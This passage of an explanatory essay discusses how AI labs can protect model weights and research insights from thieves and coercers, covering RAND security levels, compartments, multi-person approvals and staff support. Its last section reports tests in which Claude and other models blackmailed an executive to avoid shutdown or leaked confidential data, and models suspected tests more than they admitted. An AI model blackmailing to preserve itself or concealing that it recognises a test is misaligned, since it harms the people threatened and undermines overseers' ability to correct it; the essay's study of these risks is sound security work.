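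RAND warns that a thief may not need the whole model, because a compressed version can work well and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. Even then, the limit means that the theft would take 100 person-months, so a coercer would need lasting obedience rather than a single act. Ten coerced researchers could do it in ten months. If each of them has a 10 per cent chance each month of refusing or going to the police, as assumed earlier, the chance that they finish is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. One person working for 100 months would have the same chance.

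Making the weights impossible to copy would be better still. For the fifth level, RAND proposes special hardware that can run and adjust a model but cannot release its weights. An employee could not copy the weights even under threat, although a coercer who doesn't know this may still threaten them. RAND was not aware of a working version in 2024.

Such hardware would also help against plotters who have soldiers and don't need kompromat. RAND recounts that on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint any employees who resisted. Soldiers in one building can force everyone there to sign, so it would help if the other approvers worked in another city or country. But soldiers who hold the building could still run the model on the lab's own computers, unless someone elsewhere could shut it down.

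### Dividing up what people know

A limit on data does little to protect an insight that a researcher can explain in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, which limit how much each person knows. In their example, an imaginary lab has found a much cheaper way to train models, and Dr Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how the method depends on the training data.

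With no compartments, a researcher can read the full method because a colleague posts it in a chat channel open to dozens of people. At level 2, the team leader gives her only a summary. At level 3, the lab gives each compartment a codeword, and software records the transfer of the summary. At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't even know who works on the method.

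Coercers can get less from each person under this system, and at level 5 they may not know whom to threaten. But AI could help them find out. A researcher's old papers, conference talks and online profiles may reveal what they are working on, even if the lab never does. Members of a compartment therefore have to be discreet in public to stay hidden, which is hard for people whose careers depend on a reputation for good research.

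Compartments also protect the most important ideas less well. If a coercer needs five pieces of a training process from five separate teams, the model above gives a success rate of 0.6 to the power of 5, or about 8 per cent. But if one short idea produces most of the improvement, coercing one person on the right team is enough.

### Helping staff who receive threats

Support for threatened staff can be worth as much as another signature. Suppose a lab promises that people who report a threat will keep their pay and get help for their families. If this lowers the chance of compliance from 30 to 20 per cent, and raises the chance of a report from 20 to 30 per cent, the fraction in the model falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With two approvals, the coercer's chance of success is then 16 per cent, which is lower than the 22 per cent for three approvals without the promise. (The size of the effect is invented.)

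Lab staff, like federal employees, also need a way to report coercion by their own boss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask labs to protect people who report security concerns from the second level onwards. At the fourth level, RAND recommends giving staff clear instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access outside the organisation, for example to the FBI if a senior lab official is involved. That would help against an executive acting alone, but less against one working with the president.

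Confidentiality agreements can stop staff from reporting what they find. An engineer who discovers a secret loyalty in a model may be unable to describe it without revealing how the lab trains its models, which the agreement forbids. Labs could name the outside bodies that staff may always speak to, so that staff know they can report such a discovery.

A lab's leaders could abuse the records of its insider-threat program, just as the head of a government agency could. At level 4, those records would cover researchers' risky relationships, travel and communications. A security team that answers to the board instead of the chief executive would reduce this danger.

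### What the labs say, and what has happened

According to Johnson (2026), in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, Anthropic said in its October 2026 securities filing that it expects foreign governments and others to try harder to get access to its newest models as the models become better at hacking. The company also acknowledged that it has gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and may do so again. Those gaps could involve staff, but they could just as easily be weaknesses in software.

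The labs' industry body, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has concentrated on technical threats. Its director testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) recommended access controls, continuous monitoring and tests by friendly hackers, but did not discuss bribery or coercion of staff. The hearing was about cybersecurity, so the omission doesn't show that the labs ignore the problem.

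Meserole described "adversarial distillation", in which a rival gets much of a model's ability without recruiting anyone, by training its own model on a large number of the better model's answers. A foreign lab that can do this has less reason to threaten an engineer for the weights. But distillation does little to protect the people a coup would depend on, such as staff who can approve a release or witnesses who would have to stay quiet.

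The theft case that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite looks more like ambition than coercion. In 2025, US prosecutors brought new charges against a Chinese national, accusing him of uploading confidential technical information from the large American technology company where he had worked. He had left to start his own company, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention no threat against him. This fits the record of American spies, few of whom acted mainly because of coercion, but one case is weak evidence of how often lab staff are coerced.

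### Openness, privacy and foreign-born staff

AI researchers are used to discussing their work freely, and many good ideas come from combining what different teams know. Compartments make this harder. At level 4, the lab would also review papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work, and restrict foreign travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts mostly agreed on how costly such measures were and how much security they provided, but not on whether they were worth it. If only one lab adopts these measures, it may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic's filing says the company must balance safety against commercial objectives and competitive pressure, so labs are unlikely to go much beyond level 3 unless governments require it.

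Staff at level 4 would lose considerable privacy, because they would have to tell their employer about relationships that might expose them to coercion, such as an affair or ties to a relative in debt. Some would rather leave, and others would hide exactly the facts that a blackmailer could use. A lab could limit the damage by requiring these disclosures only from the few people who can copy weights or approve a release.

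Level 5 would restrict the most sensitive insights to people with one country's security clearance or an equivalent check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give cleared US persons as an example, and would rule out routine sharing with foreign-national staff. Level 5 may also require people to live on or next to the site, partly to limit unsupervised contact with outsiders. This protects staff from foreign recruiters, but makes them more dependent on their employer and less able to meet a journalist or investigator in private.

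Hostile governments can put pressure on lab staff through relatives abroad, but nationality is a poor measure of that risk. An American citizen may have a brother in Xinjiang, while a Canadian colleague may have no relatives under a hostile government. A rule that allowed only American citizens would exclude the Canadian and might miss the risk to the American.

Such a rule could also discourage the reports a lab most needs. Suppose police visit a researcher's parents in their home country. If she expects to lose her job for reporting it, she has a reason to keep quiet, and the police can also threaten to tell her employer. The purge of gay officials in the 1950s gave blackmailers leverage in the same way. A fairer policy would ask everyone the same questions, consider how exposed each person actually is, and offer a different role at the same pay to anyone whose access has to end.

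### When the blackmailer is an AI model

Labs increasingly give AI models the kind of access that insiders have, and in some tests the models have themselves resorted to blackmail. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes the best-known test. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude wrote to him and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

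Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. In some set-ups, models leaked confidential information instead. The researchers designed the situation to include a secret and a deadline that the model could hardly miss, so the results show what models could do under pressure, not how often they would do it in a real office.

By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting a "near zero" blackmail rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Graves, the company thinks the original behaviour came partly from stories in the training data about AI systems that resist being switched off. Training on the reasons for good behaviour worked much better than training on examples of it, which made little difference.

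A low rate in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside it, and a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. Anthropic has developed a technique that translates part of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Its results suggested that two other Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, suspected they were in a test more often than they said in their answers.

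Graves argues that intelligence agencies should treat an AI model with sensitive access much as they treat a trusted employee, by recording what it can see and checking it again as circumstances change. Labs could do the same with models that review code or approve requests. Such a model has no career or relatives to threaten, but whoever controls its training or instructions may be able to make it approve anything. If a lab replaced two of its three human approvers with copies of the same model, a coercer might need to coerce only the remaining human and one engineer who can change the model.
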